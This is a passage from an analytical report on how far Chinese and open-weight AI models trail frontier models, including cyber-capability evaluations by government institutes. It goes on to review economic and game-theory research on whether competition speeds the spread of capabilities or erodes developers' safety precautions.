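Most of the estimates lie between four and eight months, but some measure the lag of Chinese models and others the lag of open-weight models. The two groups are not identical, because Chinese firms also make closed models and some open-weight models come from elsewhere. They have overlapped heavily, though, since the analysis of 17 benchmarks gave almost the same results for Chinese open models as for all open models from July 2024 on.

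The consumer-hardware figure is perhaps the most surprising, because models that run on one household graphics card reach the level of the leaders' models within a year, even though they must be far smaller. The likely reasons are better methods and distillation into small models.

### Public tests and private tests

Leaked questions and tuning to the benchmark mainly inflate scores on public tests. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests the effect could be large. The model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests. The table shows some of CAISI's results.

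| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The most useful comparison is between the two software tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro is seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 34 points behind on the private one.

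But training on the answers cannot fully explain why the gaps are larger on some tests than on others. CAISI built the cyber test from challenges on a training platform run by Arizona State University, not from secret questions, and DeepSeek's model is far behind on that test too. The three tests with large gaps are also harder for every model, and scores on the others are too high to show much difference.

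Private tests may exaggerate the gap as well. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where faults in the setup can lower the scores. Some closed developers have also had access to supposedly private tests, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, and this may have made closed models look better than they were. The true gap on general tasks probably lies between the public and private figures, though it could be larger on everyday work, where the leaders have more customers and more varied data.

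### Different fields

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but similar on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber tasks.

The lag also varies across cyber tasks. UK AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The institute treats this result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks, and because GLM-5.2 may have failed from difficulty following a long plan rather than from a lack of cyber skill.

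The price of a given capability had fallen too. One full attempt on the network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developers' advertised prices. Open models can also help attackers before they match the frontier. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each.

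### The timing of releases

A follower's lag grows by a day every day between releases, and can shrink by months at once when it releases a strong new model. The measured lag therefore depends on when it is measured, and news reports appear mostly when a new model is released.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a comparison of front-end coding, which is work on the visible parts of websites and apps. It also ranked higher for general text than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less. Within a week, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 28.5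 for the best American models. In tests on 41 flaws in Chrome, it never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. If a single success counts as catching up, it had caught up with the four closed models that had completed the attack before. It was still behind by a standard of success in at least half of attempts, which the best of those models met by succeeding in six or seven out of ten.

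An even sharper disagreement arose in the autumn. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence reported on 5 October that the gap between the best Chinese and American models had narrowed to a record low of 3%, from 15% earlier in the year. The figure compares the scores of DeepSeek's model (81.1) and Anthropic's (83.4) on one benchmark, LiveBench. It doesn't measure a lag in time, and scores near the top of a test tend to converge, as the earlier discussion of success rates and task lengths explained. DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's.

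Later in the year, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. New American models had come out in between, and Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models did worse. Different indexes can also show different trends for the same models. The online post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* criticises a chart based on the Artificial Analysis index in which the gap appears to collapse at the end, and shows that Epoch AI's index gives a noticeably different curve.

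### Models that the leaders hold back

All these measurements start when a leader releases or announces a model. If a company finishes a model three months before release and a follower matches it four months after release, the follower was seven months behind. Followers may also hold models back, but an open-weight developer that publishes its best model soon after training it has less unreleased progress.

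Epoch AI mentions this limit of its own estimate, and the effect can be large. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. An estimate that left out this model would place the frontier too low and make the followers' lag look much shorter, at least for cyber capabilities.

### Is the gap closing?

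The most useful evidence comes from sources that have measured the gap more than once in the same way, but their results differ. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, although the first figure covers nearly three years and the second only five months. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. For cyber capabilities, UK AISI found that the lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 in mid-2026. Epoch AI's later figure of 6–7 months comes from different tests, so it does not show that the lag has grown again. The general gap has therefore probably not narrowed since early 2025 and may have grown a little, while followers gained on the leaders in cyber capabilities until the large advances of April 2026.

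Epoch AI suspects that the capability gap has changed little because the gap in compute has changed little. The compute gap may widen, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while export controls limit what Chinese firms can buy. Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips after US officials tightened the rules on renting them in other Asian countries. In October 2026, Anthropic announced stronger defences against distillation.

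Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as a result, but this is a projection from recent news, not a measurement. If the lag grows, it will be hard to say why, because restrictions on chips and distillation tightened at about the same time.

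## Does competition speed the spread of capabilities?

Anthropic tries to stop rivals from learning from its models, while DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download. Competition could explain both choices, so it may speed the spread of capabilities in some ways and slow it in others. Economists have studied the same question in older industries where each product builds on the last.

### Paying the first inventor and the next

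Most early economic research on patents looked at one invention at a time. Scotchmer (1991), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, pointed out that almost all technical progress builds on earlier innovators' work. The law therefore has to reward earlier innovators for the foundation they provide while leaving later innovators enough reward to make their improvements worthwhile.

Suppose an invention costs one firm $50 million to develop and earns $40 million by itself. It also allows a second firm to make an improvement that costs $50 million and earns $80 million. Together they cost $100 million and earn $120 million, so both are worth making. But if the first firm gets nothing from the improvement, it loses $10 million and so never starts. If the first firm can demand the whole $80 million, the second would lose its $50 million and won't make the improvement. Both go ahead only if the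 second pays the first between $10 million and $30 million.

The timing of the deal matters too. If the firms bargain before the second has spent anything, they have $30 million of profit to divide, and an equal split leaves both better off. If they bargain afterwards, an equal split of the $80 million gives the second firm $40 million, which is less than it spent. A firm that expects this will not invest. Early deals seem to be uncommon, at least in chemicals and pharmaceuticals. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) cites a study which found that firms in those industries agree only 23% of licences in advance.

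The example assumes that the first firm can earn only $40 million before others build on its work. A leading AI developer usually has some months in which nobody else sells an equally good model. If it can recover its costs in that time, it doesn't need a payment from followers, but a shorter lead would make those costs harder to recover.

### When an inventor gains from imitation

Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, argue that an inventor can be better off when a rival copies its invention. Their main assumptions are that innovation is sequential (each invention makes the next one possible) and complementary (two firms pursuing different lines of research are more likely to succeed than one).

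Suppose a firm working alone has a 50% chance of making each advance, each advance earns $100 million, and the first failure ends the series. On average the firm makes one advance, so it expects to earn $100 million. Now suppose a rival copies every advance at no cost and also works on the next, with its own independent 50% chance. At least one of them succeeds 75% of the time, so the expected number of advances rises from one to three. If the two firms share the revenue equally, each expects $150 million.

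If there were only one invention to make, the rival would reduce the first firm's expected revenue from $50 million to $37.5 million. The gain in the longer series comes entirely from later advances that the first firm would not have reached alone, and it depends on what each attempt costs. If each attempt costs each firm $20 million, the first firm's expected profit is $60 million alone and $70 million with a rival. If the cost per attempt is above $25 million, the first firm would do better alone.

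The inventor must also still earn a reasonable income after being copied. Bessen and Maskin assume that imitators need specialised skills or arrive after a delay, because otherwise so many would enter the market that revenue would fall to zero. In the example, if price competition leaves each firm with less than a third of the $100 million, the benefit disappears even before counting research costs.

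Bessen and Maskin offer the American software industry as evidence. Courts strengthened software patents in the 1980s and 1990s, and the firms that acquired most of them then reduced their research spending relative to sales. This fits the model, although hardware makers held most of these patents and may have had other reasons to cut research. They also mention the full-page advertisement, "Welcome, IBM. Seriously," that Apple ran in response to IBM's first personal computer in 1981.

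AI development is sequential, and followers have contributed useful ideas, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. But in the model, both firms are equally likely to make the next advance, whereas a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute may add little to the chance of a breakthrough at the largest scale. The leader also benefits only if it can learn what the follower discovers. When followers publish their methods, a leader can use them while keeping its own methods secret, which is better for the leader than the sharing in the model.

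### Close rivals and distant followers

Competition also changes how hard firms try to advance. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models two firms that make the same product, advance one step at a time and are never more than one step apart. When the firms are level, stronger competition reduces their current profits, so each has more to gain by moving ahead. When one firm is behind, it has less reason to catch up, because stronger competition reduces the profit it can expect after drawing level.

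Let P be the profit of a firm that is one step ahead. The firm behind earns nothing. The degree of competition, d, is 1 if level firms compete away all their profit and 0.5 if they collude fully, in which case each earns half of P. The follower also catches up for free at a rate h, by copying. The research rates, in expected advances a year, are then

r = √(h² + 2dP) − h for each of two level firms, and

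f = √(h² + r² + 2P) − h − r for a follower.

A higher d raises r, which lowers f. The table shows the results for P = 0.5 and h = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration.

| Competition (d) | Research rate of a level firm | Research rate of a follower | Average time to catch up | Share of time one firm is ahead | Total advances a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 18 months | 58% | 0.785 |
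| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 20 months | 67% | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 22 months | 73% | 0.790 |

As competition increases in this example, total innovation rises very slightly and then falls very slightly, a pattern economists call an inverted U. The lag changes much more, with followers taking about a quarter longer to catch up under the strongest competition than under the weakest. Half of the advances in the last column move the frontier and half are followers catching up, so the frontier moves at nearly the same pace in all three cases.

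Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and treated smaller profit margins as a sign of more competition. Innovation peaked at margins of about 5%. To check whether competition was the cause, they used privatisations, the European single market and rulings against monopolies, which changed competition in different industries at different times, and still found an inverted U. When they used research spending instead of patents, in a much smaller sample, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant.

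As predicted, the data also show a larger average productivity gap between the best firm and the rest in more competitive industries. The economists call this surprising because one would expect competition to narrow the gap by driving the least productive firms out of business.

Some of the model's assumptions do not fit AI. In the model, a leader stops doing research once it is one step ahead, because if it took another step, the follower would automatically learn the previous one. Leading AI developers keep doing research. Followers also earn money, and Chinese developers have a large home market that some American firms do not serve. This may be why a lag of several months has not discouraged them. The incentive to escape competition probably applies best to the four American developers whose models had nearly equal Arena scores in March 2026.

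In the model, innovation also peaks at a higher level of competition when copying is easier, because firms spend more time level with each other. If distillation makes AI models easier to copy than most products, AI can support more competition than other industries before innovation suffers. This assumes that easy copying doesn't take away too much of the leader's reward for moving ahead.

### Two tests from genes and patents

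The race to read the human genome is a test of how restrictions affect later research. The publicly funded Human Genome Project posted its results on an open website within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, began its own effort in 1999 and disclosed a draft in 2001. Celera used contracts to control commercial use of the genes it had read until the public project read them again, which it finished doing by 2003. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, but drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Any firm that wanted to sell a resulting product also had to negotiate a licence.

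Williams identified 1,682 genes, out of 27,882, that Celera had held in this way. By 2009 these genes averaged 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Diagnostic tests used 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. But the public project had chosen to sequence some medically important genes first, so Celera's genes may have been less promising from the start.

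To deal with this, Williams compared the same genes before and after Celera lost control of them, and found that research on them increased afterward. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which year a gene became public, so the timing was close to random. Scientists' knowledge of the 2003 genes remained roughly a year behind their knowledge of the 2002 genes. Across the tests, Williams estimates that Celera's control reduced later research and products by about 20–30%.

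Celera did not necessarily slow genetics overall. After it entered the race, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003, a change that many observers credit to Celera. Competition may therefore have produced the knowledge sooner, while Celera's restrictions slowed its use.

Patents on genes seem to have had less effect than Celera's contracts. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, on average, gene patents had no quantitatively important effect on later innovation. One possible reason is that a patent has to describe the invention publicly, while Celera charged companies for access to its data.

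A second test covers many industries. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) uses 1,357 decisions on patent validity by the US appeals court that hears patent cases. A computer randomly assigns three judges to each case, and the judges differ widely, voting against the patent in 24% to 76% of their cases. If three judges each vote against patents 30% of the time, the chance of a majority against the patent is 22%, compared with 65% if each votes against patents 60% of the time. The random assignment of judges therefore partly determines which patents survive, much as in an experiment.

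When the court invalidated a patent, other inventors' citations of it rose by an average of about 50% over the next five years. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that it reflected new research and not just publicity from the case. It appeared in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals, or mechanical technologies. Only patents owned by large firms showed the increase, and most of it came from small firms that began to build on those patents.

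Galasso and Schankerman attribute the blocking to failed bargaining. Suppose a firm could make an improvement that costs $50 million and has an 80% chance of being worth $90 million and a 20% chance of being worth $80 million. The patent owner doesn't know which. If the owner asks for $30 million, the firm always accepts. If the owner asks for $40 million, the firm accepts only in the high-value case, but the owner's expected income rises to $32 million. So the owner asks for $40 million, and one time in five nobody makes the improvement. Without the patent, two possible inventors would each fear wasting money on the same project, but by the paper's formula at least one would go ahead about 98% of the time.

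### How far these results apply to AI

Celera is the closer parallel, since AI developers also use contracts to control what customers do with their product. The finding that large owners hold back small innovators also seems relevant. A start-up that wants to build on a leading model must usually accept the developer's terms or find another model, and the developer may not know how much the start-up's idea is worth.

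But others could already read Celera's data and the patents, so when the restrictions ended, researchers gained only permission to use them. Other developers cannot read an AI developer's secret methods, so revealing those methods could help rivals more than the end of a patent would. Also, no public project will publish the same methods by a known date.

Compute has the opposite effect. A laboratory needed only modest equipment to study a newly freed gene, but a developer without enough chips could do little with a full description of how to train a frontier model, so the benefit would go mainly to a few large rivals. For these reasons, the figures of 20–30% and 50% are only evidence that restrictions on a basic technology can slow those who build on it and that the effect varies greatly between fields, not forecasts for AI.

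### Why challengers open their models

A developer that is several months behind cannot charge as much as the leader, so it gives up less by publishing its model. In return it gains users, outside improvements and a reputation that helps with hiring. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave similar reasons in a 2024 interview with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, saying that keeping technology closed gives only a temporary advantage and that his company's lasting advantage was its staff's experience.

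Chinese developers have further reasons to publish their models. Many lack the chips to serve customers around the world, but other companies can run a published model on their own hardware. Foreign customers who would not send confidential data to a Chinese service may also accept a model they can run themselves.

These developers also compete on price. When DeepSeek introduced its V2 model at a very low price in May 2024, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent soon cut their own prices. Lower prices spread the use of AI more than the ability to build it. They make distillation cheaper, since a follower pays less for each answer it trains on, but they also reduce the revenue it can spend on its next model.

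In his 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama openly did not undercut Meta's revenue because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology, and expected rivals to have similar models soon anyway. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he cited safety risks and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Meta still released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*. Meta now seems to decide for each model whether to release it openly.

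### Why leaders close theirs

OpenAI published the parameters of GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 instead. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, training compute and methods, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, since both supported the same decision.

Competition later pushed OpenAI part of the way back toward openness. Shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history on open models, though he added that changing this was not its highest priority. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Two days later it released GPT-5, a more capable model, which it kept closed. So a leading company can respond to open competitors while keeping its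 best model closed.

Leaders also restrict particular customers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the company intended to end the coding tool's access to its models, with a proposed date of 12 November. SpaceX develops the Grok models, so the acquisition had made a large customer part of a competitor. A coding tool handles programmers' requests and models' answers, which would be useful to any firm that trains its own models. The decision shows that competition can lead to restrictions, but it doesn't show that this restriction slows SpaceX down. Cursor could still offer models from SpaceX and any other developer willing to supply them.

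If only one company sold a model of a certain quality, it could cut off a follower completely. If four companies sell comparable models, the follower needs access to only one of them, and each company has a reason to keep the revenue if the others are going to supply the follower anyway. A single firm's restriction will therefore achieve less in a competitive market, unless the leaders coordinate or a government imposes the same rule on all of them.

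### Faster progress and faster diffusion

Competition could bring a capability to followers sooner without shortening their lag behind the leader. Suppose a leader reaches a new level of capability every 12 months and a follower reaches each level 12 months later. The table shows when each reaches the fourth level from now if competition doubles the pace of progress, halves the lag, or does both.

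| Effect of competition | Leader reaches level 4 | Follower reaches level 4 | Lag | Levels behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 48 | Month 60 | 12 months | 1 |
| Faster progress | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months | 2 |
| Faster diffusion | Month 48 | Month 54 | 6 months | 0.5 |
| Both | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months | 1 |

In the second row, the follower gets the capability two years sooner than it would without competition, but it is further behind the frontier in capability. Someone who looked only at the follower's date would conclude that competition sped up diffusion, when it only sped up the frontier. In the last row, the lag halves but the distance in capability stays the same, so someone who looked only at that distance would miss the faster diffusion.

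The measured lags are hard to interpret. The general lag between open and closed models has not clearly narrowed since early 2025, although many strong open-weight models have appeared. Competition may have had no effect on the lag, or it may have helped followers and leaders equally. It may also have narrowed the lag while other changes, such as the leaders' growing advantage in compute, widened it.

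Competition may also lead a firm to release a finished model immediately. Followers would then match it sooner, but the measured lag would stay the same because researchers count from the release date.

The best-supported claim is that competition leads some challengers to publish models they might otherwise have kept closed. This directly helps other followers. It is much less certain whether it helps them narrow the gap with the leaders, since the leaders can use the same work.

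### What would identify the effect

A convincing test would compare similar capabilities that face stronger and weaker competition for reasons unrelated to how easy they are to copy. A simple comparison between fields does not meet this condition. For example, many firms compete in coding and few in protein design, but coding also has automatic tests that make training easier, so followers might catch up quickly even with less competition.

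A sudden change in one market would be more useful. If a large competitor unexpectedly entered or left one field, researchers could calculate

effect = (lag after − lag before) in that field − (lag after − lag before) in a similar field.

If the lag fell from eight months to five in the first field and from eight to seven in the second, the estimated effect would be a two-month reduction. The researchers would have to measure the leaders' rate of progress in the same way, to distinguish faster spread of capabilities from faster progress by the leaders. They would also need to know when firms finished their models, which is usually secret.

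Nobody appears to have made this comparison for AI developers. The release of R1 is hard to use because it affected nearly every field at once and also taught followers a new method, so it changed both competition and the ease of copying. The loss of access to one supplier, as at Cursor, affects a single field but perhaps too few firms for a comparison. Even the analysis of 17 benchmarks found only about 110 lags, many of which involve the same few models. Aghion and colleagues had 22 years of data and reforms that reached different industries at different times, and nothing comparable exists yet for AI.

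## Does competition make developers take less care?

Competition's effect on safety, like its effect on diffusion, is hard to measure because data is lacking. Outsiders can't observe how much testing a company would have done if it had no rivals, so most research on the question uses game theory. Researchers specify what each developer can choose and what it gains or loses, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. Results vary between models, mostly because the models differ in a few assumptions.

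### How a narrow lead reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

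A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's "enmity" toward that rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To win, the second team must set its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level, so its expected payoff is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest level of safety that still keeps the second team from competing:

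s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is greater than e.

For example, if e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. The second team could win by lowering its own safety to 0.4, but its expected payoff would be 0.4, the same as it gets by staying behind (0.8 × 0.5). If the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the leader stays at 0.8, the second team can win with a safety level of almost 0.7 and would do so. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

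Information about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when e is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams have much more reason to undercut each other on safety when they know the race is close. Teams that know nothing about where they stand choose their precautions for an average race, in which a small cut seldom changes the winner.

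In this model, shared progress narrows the leading developer's lead. A developer that publishes its methods loses some of the lead it could have used to take precautions, and distillation has a similar effect. Leading developers therefore have a safety argument for secrecy under this model, but secrecy is also in their commercial interest, and a leader might not use its lead for safety.

How much care a developer takes depends on the gap to its closest rival. Four American developers had nearly equal Arena scores in March 2026, so a Chinese follower several months behind would hardly affect their choice. If the formula were literally true, companies this close would take almost no precautions. They do take some, probably in part because the real race doesn't end when one company wins. A company that comes second can still sell its model and can come first the next time.

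### Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects safety. AGI means a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In the paper, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

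Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20, and is otherwise worth 100 to the firm that builds it. With two equal firms, each can expect 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20, or 8. With ten equal firms and the same risk, each can expect 4 − 12, or −8. But a firm that withdraws while the other nine continue can expect −12, so it stays in the race. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, this may help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions of dollars building it.

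The same threshold determines how extra money and chips affect safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It makes AGI more dangerous when there are many firms but can make it safer when there are few, presumably because a firm that expects to benefit from AGI has more reason to spend on preventing a catastrophe. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

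Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the incentive to hurry. The model covers a "takeoff" period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. If it goes more slowly, safety research has more time to reduce the danger at each stage. In equilibrium, each laboratory slows down until one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by only

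N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A common rule designed for the best outcome for all three would keep slowing them down until a month's delay was worth only 0.25%.

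| Situation in Gan's calibration | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four laboratories racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three laboratories would race at that speed. These figures are therefore not forecasts, because Gan assumed that the laboratories race and calculated how much an early arrival must improve their odds of winning the prize. No value of κ fits if the full-speed risk is below about 12% or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months.

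Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about numbers. Players choose how few restrictions to put on a technology, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless player's choice. A player that is more careful than that gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium everyone matches the most reckless. In Polborn's example, the chance of catastrophe in the best equilibrium is

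1 / (1 + [N² / (N − 1)] × [(1 + v/N) / (αv)]),

where v is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology. Let v be 0.1, so that players fear catastrophe ten times as much as they want to win, and let α be 30. The chance of catastrophe is then 42% with two players, 39% with three, 32% with five and 21% with ten. A single developer would take no risk at all. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible.

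More players reduce the risk here because a small relaxation of the rules is less likely to decide the winner among ten players than between two, while the player who relaxes them still faces the whole loss, however many players there are. In Gan's main version, by contrast, each laboratory produces an equal share of the danger, a third with three laboratories and a quarter with four, so its own haste adds less to the total as others enter. When Gan instead keeps the danger from each laboratory constant, adding rivals can make each one race less, although the total risk still rises in the calibrated cases.

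Polborn's result also depends on who enters. If a third player values winning twice as much as the first two, with v = 0.2, the same formula gives a risk of 56%, up from 42%. Adding one reckless developer would make all of them more reckless, but adding a cautious one would not make the others cautious. This seems the more useful conclusion for AI, where better methods and cheaper chips gradually let more developers reach a given level of capability.

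### Releasing too early and waiting for others

Developers also compete over when to release a finished product. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can release now or test for one period before deciding whether to release. Each firm's technology may be unsafe, and releasing it reveals whether it is. The firm can then withdraw an unsafe technology, but society has already suffered the harm, and the firm bears only part of it. The first firm to release wins a larger share of the market.

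The economists compare the result with what would maximise the two firms' joint profit. Competition can lead both to release early when waiting would earn them more jointly. Being first has value only if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, since otherwise there is no rival to take customers from. Early release is therefore more attractive when the two technologies are similar. If each has an 80% chance of being safe, both are safe 64% of the time when the chances are independent, but 80% of the time when the technologies are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe.

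Cumulative progress makes AI models similar because developers draw on the same designs, data and teacher models. The models may therefore share the same flaws. Shared progress also encourages developers to rush, because it narrows the leader's advantage and makes it more likely that if one developer's product works, a rival's will too.

But similarity also lets each firm learn from what happens to its rival's product. If internal tests are imprecise, a firm can learn more this way than by testing its own product. Each firm may then wait for the other to go first, even when their joint profit would be highest if both released immediately. In the model, firms release too early when the risk of unsafe technology is low and wait too long when it is higher. If the risk is higher still, neither firm releases early, with or without competition.

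A company can learn from a rival only if it can withdraw a bad product before the product does lasting damage. It can stop offering a model that gives poor medical advice on its own service, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model after release. A catastrophe might also leave no second period in which to use the lesson.

### When rivals can restrain each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time and see what the other does. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, but above it a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

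In an example with invented numbers, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 30% a year, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 20%. The safety threshold rises at half of full speed. For simplicity, the annual hazard is the same anywhere above the threshold.

- If both firms race, each one's profits grow by a net 10% a year. If both keep to the safe speed, growth is 5%. Restraint thus costs each firm five percentage points, so if the hazard is below 5% a year, only racing is an equilibrium.
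- A leader that slows to the safe speed while its rival keeps racing gives up half of 30%, or 15 points. If the hazard is above 15%, the leader would slow down even then, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.
- Between 5% and 15%, both outcomes are possible. Each firm restrains itself if it expects the other to do the same, and races if it doesn't.

In general, the two boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, α is the gain from a firm's own progress, and β is the loss from its rival's progress. If safety progressed at 90% of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 1% and 3%, because keeping to the safe speed would barely slow a firm down. However, firms that start far above the threshold may keep racing even when the hazard is high, because safety would take too long to catch up.

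In the middle range, restraint depends on each firm noticing quickly when the other abandons it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that secretly speeds up can then gain a lead before the other responds. In the example, with a discount rate of 15% a year, their formula implies that restraint breaks down if the delay is longer than about one year when the hazard is 6%, or almost six years when it is 10%. Leading AI developers have such a delay, since their internal models are more capable than those they sell.

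Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) looks at monitoring in a harsher setting, where firms can only continue or stop for good, and the danger comes from advancing the technology rather than using it. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by the point where the hazard of continuing equals the percentage gain in profit from advancing alone. If they learn of it slowly, in some equilibria neither ever stops and a disaster is certain. If they learn of it fairly quickly, they stop too late, by an average amount at most proportional to the delay in learning.

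Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. When trust is low, both firms always race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can do harm at first, because it encourages each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes even faster.

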